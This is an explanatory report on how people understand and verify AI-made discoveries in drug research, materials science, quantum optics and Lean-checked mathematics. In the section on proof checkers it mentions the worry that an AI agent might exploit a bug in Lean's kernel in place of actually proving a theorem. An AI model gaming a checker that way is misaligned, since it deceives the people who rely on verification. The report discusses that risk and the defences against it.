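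Abaucin, which Stokes's group reported in 2023, followed a similar course. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network screened more than 6,500 molecules for activity against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a common cause of hospital infections. The researchers narrowed its suggestions to nine, and then to abaucin. This time resistant bacteria did appear, with mutations close to a gene for the Lol system, which carries fatty proteins called lipoproteins to the outer membrane. Gene activity also pointed to this system.

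Antibiotics are probably the easiest drugs to explain this way. Bacteria multiply in under an hour, and those that survive the drug often have mutations that help show how it works. Researchers can't use the same method to learn how lithium treats mania. The published cases may also overstate how well AI-found drugs are understood, because teams may have more trouble publishing a promising molecule when they don't know how it works.

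### Enterololin

AI helped find how enterololin works, but not the drug itself. Stokes, by then at McMaster University in Canada, was looking for an antibiotic against a type of *E. coli* that can worsen Crohn's disease. In *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, Catacutan, Tran and colleagues screened 10,747 molecules using conventional methods and found one that stopped this group of bacteria while leaving most other gut microbes alone.

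The team then used DiffDock to predict which protein enterololin would bind. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* reports that within a few minutes DiffDock pointed to LolCDE, part of the same transport system that abaucin disrupts. Three kinds of experiment supported this prediction. Resistant bacteria mostly had mutations in the genes for LolC and LolE, the drug changed the activity of genes tied to lipoprotein transport, and the researchers saw matching effects when they used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to turn down the suspected target. The work took about six months, whereas MIT CSAIL says such studies usually take 18 months to two years or more.

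DiffDock probably accounts for only part of the time saved. It had placed just 38 percent of ligands correctly in the test that AlphaFold 3 did well on, so its prediction was no more than a good lead. Catacutan and colleagues also used the molecule's chemical parts as a guide, and the laboratory already knew the Lol system from abaucin. The resistant bacteria might have led them to LolCDE anyway, as resistant bacteria had with abaucin. Nobody repeated the study without DiffDock, so the year or more that AI saved is an estimate.

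Knowing the mechanism has already helped researchers work out the drugs' limits. Gartrell and colleagues note that *A. baumannii* has a different version of the transporter than *E. coli* does, which probably helps explain why each drug works on such a narrow range of bacteria. Enterololin is also weak on its own, because it has trouble getting through the outer membrane. Combined with SPR741, which loosens this membrane, it stopped a patient's strain at about one five-hundredth of the concentration it needed alone. The researchers gave mice the two together.

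Stokes sees explaining how antibiotics work as harder than finding them. He told MIT CSAIL that "the problem isn't finding molecules that kill bacteria in a dish," and that developers also need to know what the molecules do inside bacteria. AI could shorten that work for many drugs, but Regina Barzilay, whose MIT laboratory developed DiffDock, says in MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* that using AI to find an antibiotic's mechanism is still uncommon.

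### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, started with a proposed mechanism. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within several years. Insilico's software ranked proteins that might drive the scarring, and the company chose an enzyme called TNIK. Other models then generated molecules that should block the enzyme. Insilico took about 18 months from choosing the target to choosing a drug candidate, and made fewer than 80 molecules in that time.

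A 12-week trial in China, with results published in June 2025, tested three dosing schedules against a placebo in 71 patients, mainly to check safety. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 milliliters more than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 milliliters. The difference was nearly 119 milliliters, but the groups were small. Combining the published margins of error gives a range of roughly −11 to 248 milliliters for the difference, which just includes no effect. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhea.

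Choosing a target for a drug doesn't show that the drug works by acting on it. In 2019 Ann Lin, Jason Sheltzer and colleagues tested ten cancer drugs by using CRISPR to remove the drugs' supposed targets from cancer cells. The drugs killed the cells just as well without the targets, so they must have worked in some other way. Several had already reached human trials. Blood samples from the rentosertib trial showed falls in some proteins linked to scarring, which fits the TNIK explanation, but another mechanism could produce the same falls.

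The largest gap in understanding is therefore rentosertib's limits, followed by whether blocking TNIK is what helps patients. AI produced a specific hypothesis about the mechanism before the drug existed, so researchers did not have to wait for one. AI has shortened the wait for proof in people much less, because lungs scar slowly and a larger trial has to follow patients for longer than 12 weeks.

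### What regulators ask for

If rentosertib does well in larger trials, Insilico won't have to prove that TNIK is the reason. US law requires a company to show that a drug is safe for its intended use and to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. European regulators judge a drug's quality, safety and efficacy. Neither requires a known mechanism. US labeling rules require the company to summarize what is known about the mechanism and to say so if it is unknown, as modafinil's label does.

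Knowing a drug's mechanism still affects approval indirectly. A company has to study how the body absorbs and clears the drug and what harm it does in animals, which is easier if the company knows what the drug binds to. US regulators can also count evidence about the mechanism as support when a company has only one good trial.

In November 2025 the leaders of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for some custom-made treatments, aimed largely at diseases too rare for an ordinary trial. A developer would have to know the disease's biological cause, show that the treatment had acted on it, and show that patients improved. A known mechanism would partly make up for missing trial data, the reverse of modafinil's case.

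The rules for ordinary drugs give developers little reason to keep looking for an explanation of how a drug works once it has passed its trials. Most of the pressure to find one comes earlier, from people like Stokes who need to know how a molecule works to improve it. If AI systems become good enough to improve molecules without that knowledge, the pressure could weaken.

### An enzyme system with no known job

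On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a biological finding that its scientists couldn't explain. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at the company, describes how Claude searched 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Claude found a family of these enzymes in large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA, in units of about 200 letters. The company named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

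*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search, which ran for 21.5 hours without human input, used 949 agent sessions, and scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins. The agents sent 19 reports to people for review. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems, and searched the literature before writing its report.

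The repeats attracted attention because they resemble CRISPR, which bacteria use against viruses and which people have turned into a gene-editing tool. The resemblance doesn't show that ART edits anything. During infection, the virus makes the repeats into separate short RNAs. In published data, these accounted for as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA at one point, so they probably do something. But Constantin points out that the team has yet to show that the enzyme does anything, let alone with these RNAs.

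For ART, people know more about how the AI system found the result than about the result itself. ART has no known function for the virus, but Yoon and colleagues have transcripts of the sessions, and they traced the agent's detection of the repeats to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. For the antibiotic NG1, people know more about the drug than about how the AI system found it.

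Credit for seeing the pattern first is also disputed. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't demonstrate it, but he suspects that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

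Session transcripts can show what instructions people gave, but not everything a model absorbed in training. The dispute does little harm to the biology, though, because anyone with the DNA sequences can look for the repeats. If Mestre reached the same conclusion independently, the pattern is a little more likely to matter.

Nobody relies on ART yet, so it carries little intellectual debt. That could change if companies plan gene editors around it before anyone knows what it does. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) notes that CRISPR was also first seen as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Japanese researchers described that repeat in 1987, but no experiment showed that it helps bacteria fight viruses until 2007. Biologists have much better tools now and may explain ART far sooner. But Claude produced its 19 reports in less than a day. If each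 one took a laboratory six months to explain, as enterololin did, a team explaining them one at a time would need nine and a half years.

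## How have AI claims about materials and physics experiments been checked?

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, and it considered about 380,000 of them stable. Chemists had previously known of roughly 48,000 stable inorganic crystals, including those they had found only by calculation. GNoME gave them a far longer list to work through than Claude's 19 reports, which would take years to explain one at a time.

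GNoME generated many of its candidate crystals by swapping elements in known ones. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy from its atoms and their neighbors. DeepMind then ran a slower quantum-mechanical calculation on the promising candidates and trained the network on the results, which improved the next round of estimates.

A crystal counts as stable if it can't lower its energy by splitting into other compounds. Chemists measure this with

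Δ*E* = *E* − min Σ *xᵢEᵢ*

*E* is the candidate's energy per atom. The sum is the energy per atom of a mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition, where compound *i* contains a fraction *xᵢ* of the atoms. The minimum is the energy of the lowest-energy mixture. If Δ*E* is zero or negative, the candidate should be stable.

The calculation applies only at absolute zero, assumes that every element has its own fixed positions in the crystal, and doesn't show how to make the material. DeepMind reported that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. That is about 0.2 percent of the 380,000 predicted structures, but that share is a poor measure of how many predictions are wrong, because hardly anyone has tried to make the rest.

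### The A-Lab

On the day DeepMind announced GNoME, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making predicted compounds. According to *Machine Learning-Empowered Electromagnetic Wave Absorbing Materials*, AI proposes what to make, robots mix and heat powders, X-rays show what they made, and AI uses the result to plan the next attempt. Malone (2026) reports in *AI's black box problem* that the A-Lab ran 355 experiments in 17 days and made 41 novel materials. The team had targeted 58, so it claimed a success rate of 71 percent.

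Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised doubts in public. He and Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton then reviewed 43 products in the A-Lab paper, two more than the headline number. In March 2024 they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Some of the errors came from misreading the X-ray data. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give, then adjusts the structure to match the measurement. The chemists found automated matches so poor that a trained person would have rejected them. They also found that other researchers had already reported some of the compounds.

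The most common error was overlooking disorder. Two metals with similar atoms can often swap places, so a real crystal may have them scattered at random over the same positions. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for example, mix this way in any proportion. A calculation that gives each metal its own positions can make a particular mixture look like a new compound. Palgrave, Schoop and their colleagues judged that two-thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

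Disordered crystals often form instead of ordered ones because heat favors random arrangements. The more stable arrangement at a given temperature is the one with the lower free energy. Scattering equal numbers of two metals randomly over the same positions lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per metal atom, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per metal atom, or 38 meV per atom in an oxide with one oxygen for each metal. The ordered crystal forms only if order saves more energy than that. GNoME's network is typically off by about 11 meV per atom, so ignoring disorder can matter more than the network's own errors.

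To find these problems, the critics had to know which elements tend to swap places, what an acceptable X-ray match looks like, and what other chemists had made over the past century. They also had to know what evidence to expect. In theory, an ordered crystal usually produces a few extra X-ray peaks that its disordered version lacks, so when those peaks were missing, the critics could reject the claim that an ordered crystal had been made.

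Ceder conceded that people could analyze the X-ray data better, but defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a reasonable defense of the robots' work, since they made many compounds without help, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new.

The original number is still cited despite the criticism. Malone, writing in July 2026, gives the 41 novel materials as a clear demonstration of AI-guided discovery and doesn't mention the dispute. Malone also attributes the A-Lab to Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, although it is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Someone who builds on the 41 materials today takes on verification debt even though chemists checked the claim more than two years ago.

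### Have newer systems done better?

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, did a similar review of GNoME itself in 2024. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, believable and useful all at once. More than 18,000 of the predicted crystals contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, so almost nobody could use them. They expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds but hadn't found any.

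In January 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, a model that generates crystals with requested properties. The team asked for a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and had one candidate made, TaCr₂O₆, which measured 169. They acknowledged that the tantalum and chromium atoms in the sample were partly mixed up. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the sample was a disordered compound known since 1972, and that MatterGen's training data had included it. A detailed paper had described the same mistake, taking a known disordered compound for a new material, a year earlier.

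An MIT-led team had a better result later in 2025 with SCIGEN, which makes a generative model follow chosen geometric patterns. The model produced over 10 million candidates, about a million passed a first stability check, and the team simulated 26,000 of those in detail. Chemists made two of them, the previously unknown compounds TiPdBi and TiPbSb, which is far too few to estimate a success rate.

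Screening keeps getting faster. *Low-Dimensional Materials*, a 2026 review, reports that Bagheri and colleagues screened more than 150,000 crystals and identified 887 that might peel into sheets and were missing from the reference databases of two-dimensional materials. These classifications are computed, so researchers still have to test whether the crystals peel. Researchers have also begun to train models that predict which compounds will be disordered, which would let software catch the A-Lab's most common error. They could do this because chemists had already identified that error.

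A laboratory confirmation rate for materials has to account for both whether the laboratory made the predicted crystal and whether that crystal was new. For the A-Lab, the number of new crystals may be zero out of 43.

### Experiments that looked like mistakes

In physics, by contrast, correct designs have often looked wrong. Mario Krenn, now a professor at the University of Tübingen, began designing experiments by computer as a student in Vienna, when his group couldn't find a way to produce a certain quantum effect with its equipment. In the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments* (2026), Krenn recalls writing a search program in a few hours, leaving it running overnight and finding a proposed solution the next day. The program, MELVIN, combined lasers, crystals and other components at random and kept useful combinations for later searches.

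One of the AI's solutions made so little sense that Krenn first suspected a bug, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*. The design used crystals that turn laser light into pairs of photons. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Krenn says he had expected each crystal to contribute one pair. He and his colleagues eventually worked out the explanation and published it in 2017. If photon pairs from different crystals leave along the same paths, it is impossible to tell which crystal produced them. The possibilities then combine into a single entangled state, in which measurements on the photons are linked more closely than classical physics allows.

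Krenn also doubted a design for entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted. Anton Zeilinger and colleagues had proposed the standard design in 1993. When Krenn's student Sören Arlt searched for a better one, the result looked nothing like it. Krenn told Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, "I was convinced that it must be wrong." The group's separate mathematical analysis showed that the new design would work and was simpler than Zeilinger's. In December 2024 a team at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that the design worked.

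In both cases an expert misjudged what was plausible. This did no lasting harm because the physicists could check the designs with equations they trust.

### How does Theseus make a design readable?

Krenn's group usually needed weeks to understand one of its early designs. Around 2019 the group started looking for a faster way, but found that its members couldn't consistently define understanding. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes how they found an answer in the work of the philosopher Henk de Regt.

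De Regt and Dennis Dieks hold that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible if scientists can "qualitatively recognize characteristic consequences" of it without doing exact calculations. In this sense, a physicist understands a setup if they can say roughly what will happen when a mirror moves, and why, without needing a computer to find out.

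Theseus, which the group introduced in 2021, applies this idea by representing each experiment as a graph. In Krenn's slides, each point is a photon path and each line is a photon pair. A line's color gives the photons' mode, a property such as polarization, and its weight gives the pair's amplitude, which determines how strongly that possibility contributes.

Suppose an experiment has four paths, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, drawn as points on a graph, and physicists keep only the runs in which one photon arrives on each path. Each such run corresponds to a way of pairing off all four points. If the lines *a–b* and *c–d* are red and the lines *a–c* and *b–d* are blue, there are two such pairings, one red and one blue. Nothing reveals which one occurred, so the photons end up in an entangled combination of the two. A third color can use the remaining lines, *a–d* and *b–c*, but a fourth won't fit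 in this scheme because there are only three ways to pair off four points. Anyone who can read the graph can see this without solving an equation, as de Regt's test requires.

Theseus finds a design by starting with a graph that has far more lines than it needs. It adjusts the weights until the graph produces the desired state, then removes lines as long as the graph still produces it. The few lines that remain usually show the idea behind the design. In one case, Theseus found a way to produce entangled pairs of two-level particles along with a signal that the pairs had been produced. Krenn and Champion report that the group saw at once why it worked and extended it to particles with more levels. This is good evidence that the group understood the idea, because they used it on a problem the program hadn't solved.

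PyTheus, the open-source successor, has found 100 designs, according to *When AI meets quantum information* (2026). The group's latest method uses a language model to write Python code for a whole family of experiments. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) explains that the same code produces both small and larger cases, so researchers can see the rule that connects them. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) points out that the model does not check its own output. Physicists have to run the code and test the designs.

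### The gravitational-wave detectors

Krenn's designs for gravitational-wave detectors are the hardest of his to understand. The LIGO observatory in the United States sends laser light back and forth along two four-kilometer arms arranged in an L. A passing gravitational wave changes the arms' relative length by less than the width of a proton. Hundreds of physicists have spent decades refining the layout.

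Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for other layouts for gravitational wave detectors in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025). Their template was a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to 463 adjustable numbers. Making a mirror fully transparent in effect removes it, so changing the numbers also changes the layout. Their program, Urania, ran a thousand searches at a time and used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

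For a fair comparison, the team also tuned more than 50 settings in Voyager, the planned next-generation LIGO design. Any design that beat the tuned Voyager therefore had to have a better layout, not just better settings.

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs that beat Voyager | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Early black holes | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
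| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| After neutron stars merge | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

These add up to 59, although the 2023 version of the paper mostly gives the total as 50. The gains could matter a lot to astronomers, because a detector with twice the range covers eight times the volume of space. But all the gains are simulated, and the comparison leaves out thermal noise, the tiny jitter that heat causes in the mirrors.

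The paper explains three of the designs. The team first simplified them with software that tried each component at its most and least transparent, keeping any change that hardly affected the sensitivity. The physicists then simplified them further by hand. This halved the sensitivity of the neutron-star design, so the version they explain is worse than the one Urania found.

The team also tested its explanations. The supernova design contains a short cavity with 10-gram mirrors, light enough for the laser beam to move. The team reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move, and compared the results. Letting the mirrors move made the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little noise. Physicists already knew a simpler version of this effect from LIGO.

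The all-purpose design took months to understand. It sends the light through an extra three-kilometer ring before it reaches the detector. Rana Adhikari of Caltech told Quanta Magazine that he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. His team realized that the ring probably reduces quantum noise in a way that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. He estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if the idea had been available when it was built, a much smaller improvement than those in the table.

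Krenn and Champion give a more pessimistic account than the paper does, writing that after half a year of analysis the team still did not understand the "underlying big picture" of the detector designs. Both accounts can be right, because the physicists can say what the ring and the light mirrors do in three simplified designs, but they have no general principle for working out what the other fifty or so have in common, or how to design the next one. By de Regt's test, they understand only some parts of the designs.

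### Krenn's view

Krenn expects physicists to get solutions they can't understand, probably soon. He thinks this would be unacceptable because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science." Others in the field worry less. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone that he cares more about whether people can reproduce a result than whether they can interpret the model behind it.

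Krenn is still hopeful that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break a baffling solution into parts that people can understand. He and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that would answer questions, draw diagrams, invent further examples and set exercises. They point out that we don't learn from other people by inspecting their brains. They admit that they have seen no practical effort to build one for science.

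They also argue that a machine design that beats every human one must contain ideas people can learn from. This is plausible for the detectors, because the comparison with a tuned Voyager shows that better settings can't be the whole explanation. But "must" seems too strong, since a design could owe its advantage to dozens of small interactions that don't form an idea anyone could use elsewhere. The team lost sensitivity when it simplified the neutron-star design, which may be a hint of this.

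### Why did the two fields turn out differently?

Chemists used their existing knowledge to show that the A-Lab's claims were false, whereas Krenn's group has designs that are probably right but that it only partly understands. Much of the difference comes from the simulations. The equations for light in an interferometer are extremely accurate, and physicists can use them to check a design separately from the search that found it. The stability calculation for crystals is also good, but it leaves out disorder, and calculating a compound's energy can't show whether someone has already made it.

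The contrast shrinks when a physics simulation also leaves something out. Urania at first tested designs at too few frequencies, and it produced useless ones with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies. The team fixed this by testing 100 frequencies. The team later found that thermal noise in designs with short cavities was "unacceptably high," so it raised the minimum length from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and searched again. The all-purpose design still needs better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies. People caught these problems because they knew what affects a real detector, much as Schoop and Palgrave knew how real crystals behave.

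Physicists could settle the argument over entanglement swapping by building the experiment in a laboratory, but they can't build 59 versions of LIGO, which took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection. Someone has to choose a design before it can be tested at full scale, and a funding agency will probably want to know why it should work.

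## What is missing when a machine-checked proof is not understood?

Mathematicians can test a proof without running an experiment or a clinical trial. If they write it in a language that a computer can read, a program called a proof checker can confirm every step, whether or not anyone understands why the result is true.

People can also check a proof themselves without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow worked through its main result, the switching lemma, until he felt he had checked every step. When he started to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He didn't really understand the lemma until years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote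 a different proof of it.

### What does a proof checker guarantee?

Most mathematicians who use a proof checker use Lean. It accepts a proof only if a small program at its core, the kernel, can verify every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author or the rest of the software. The kernel could have bugs, and AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the worry that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has seen no agent try this without being asked. Lean users guard against bugs by running important proofs through several separately written checkers. Breitner added con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

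A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's version looks right but allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof.

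Buzzard wants people to ask four questions about any proof that an AI system wrote in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, though this can take a powerful machine. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM.

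Only someone who knows the mathematics can answer the first question, and it gets harder when the statement uses definitions that nobody has vetted. Experts check what goes into Lean's shared library, Mathlib, which holds over 100,000 definitions (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Anyone who states a theorem using only those definitions has little left to verify. But Mathlib still lacks much of what is needed to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. One attempt just to state it in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

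### The four-color theorem and Thurston

Philosophers were arguing about computer proofs long before Lean. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no neighboring regions match. They showed that the smallest map needing a fifth color would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that no such map could contain any of them. This took more than a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

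In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof had always been something a mathematician could read through and find convincing, but anyone who accepted Appel and Haken's result was partly relying on an experiment with a machine. He compared this to a community of Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought mathematicians who accepted the result had changed what they meant by a proof, though he did not claim that the theorem was false.

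Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt about errors in 2005, when he verified a shorter version of the proof, with 633 arrangements, in the proof checker Coq. But readers still had to trust a computer. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes the same point about Lean in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He says he believes Lean-checked claims but calls this "basically an appeal to authority." That seems right, although people can test this authority unusually well. The Martians could only ask Simon again, but anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the check with a different program.

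In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that people were unhappy with the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, though few seriously doubted it. He thought mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think about mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of that.

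Thurston had learned this partly from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style few people could absorb. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. Some advised students to stay away because they thought Thurston was about to finish it, although he believed many good questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods, and that field grew. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that correct proofs could make later claims harder to check if they lead experts to leave the field.

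### How quickly did people understand the proofs of 2026?

AI systems settled several famous problems in the second half of 2026. People took anywhere from days to an unknown number of months to understand the proofs.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | September 8 | Mathematicians were still working on it a month later |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | By October 19 | Experts had unpacked it by October 19 |
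| Refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) | October 26 | Complexity theorists wrote simpler proofs within days |
| Computer check of the classification of finite simple groups | October 26 | Group theorists had built the human proof over decades |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Early November | Experts understood it within the month |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | Nobody understood it two days later |

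The Navier–Stokes prize problem asks whether a smooth flow of fluid can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's model proved that it can if a suitable smooth force acts on the fluid. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. OpenAI released a machine-checkable Lean proof with its manuscript. Computational Complexity (2026) reported the next day that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge were already working on a rival proof, based on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Mathematicians were slow to digest OpenAI's manuscript even though some of them already knew the surrounding ideas well.

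OpenAI's October release of 722 papers gave mathematicians much more to read. According to Friedman, its models spent an average of three hours on each result. Many readers complained that the papers were badly written, although Fortnow points out that early versions of human proofs often have the same problem. He gave up on fully understanding some important human proofs and trusted the people who had read them.

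Buzzard found that the Lean code in the October release was easy to misread as a guarantee. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from partway through. OpenAI had never claimed that it proved more. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Readers had to compare each paper with its code to find out which results had been verified.

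Complexity theorists understood the refutation of ETH, the hypothesis about the logic problem 3-SAT, much faster. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali simplified the proof quickly by giving up the best possible bound on the running time, which let them keep only the main idea. Bernardo Subercaseaux evidently understood the result well enough to notice a consequence for a different question, how fast an ordinary machine can imitate one that guesses correctly at every step.

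On the site Hexagon, the page for Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), describes the text as mainly AI-generated and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts."

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Suppose a low-degree polynomial takes many yes-or-no inputs, always has a value between 0 and 1, and varies noticeably. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that at least one input must then have a noticeable influence on the value. The probability that a quantum computer answers yes after reading only a few inputs is such a polynomial. If they are right, an ordinary computer could repeatedly read the most influential remaining input and soon estimate the quantum computer's answer in most cases.

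The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a system that ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on its third day. Lean accepted the proof, and in his post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Aaronson reported that human experts had gone through it and understood it. He and Ambainis had worked out long before what would follow if the conjecture were true, so the experts had to understand only the proof.

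### Checking a proof that people had already explained

Mathematicians understood the classification of finite simple groups decades before they had fully checked it. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetry, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem lists them all as a few regular families plus 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The proof, written by many people, runs to about 15,000 pages. Experts announced that it was complete in the early 1980s, but it had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled only in 2004.

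Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version of the theorem's proof in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Experts who could explain the proof had missed these errors, so a proof needs checking even when people understand it.

The new version also has a part that people haven't checked. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them in an AI-written library outside Mathlib. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence for the statement, by far, is that Axiom's code proves it.

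A machine-checked proof is reasonable evidence that the definitions in the theorem are right, but it would catch only some mistakes. Suppose the formal theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the checker would accept the proof.

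### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. If the hypothesis is true, the function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is one half, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

On November 20, Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge had tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop."

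Checking the proof took about a day. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. The restriction to standard axioms matters because an author could otherwise add the conclusion as an assumption. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had helped find the proof, but dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same exported file.

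The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the answer to all four of Buzzard's questions was yes. Even the first was easy to answer, since the statement was already in Mathlib. Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof, as Cornelißen points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). Cornelißen adds that nobody had yet understood the proof.

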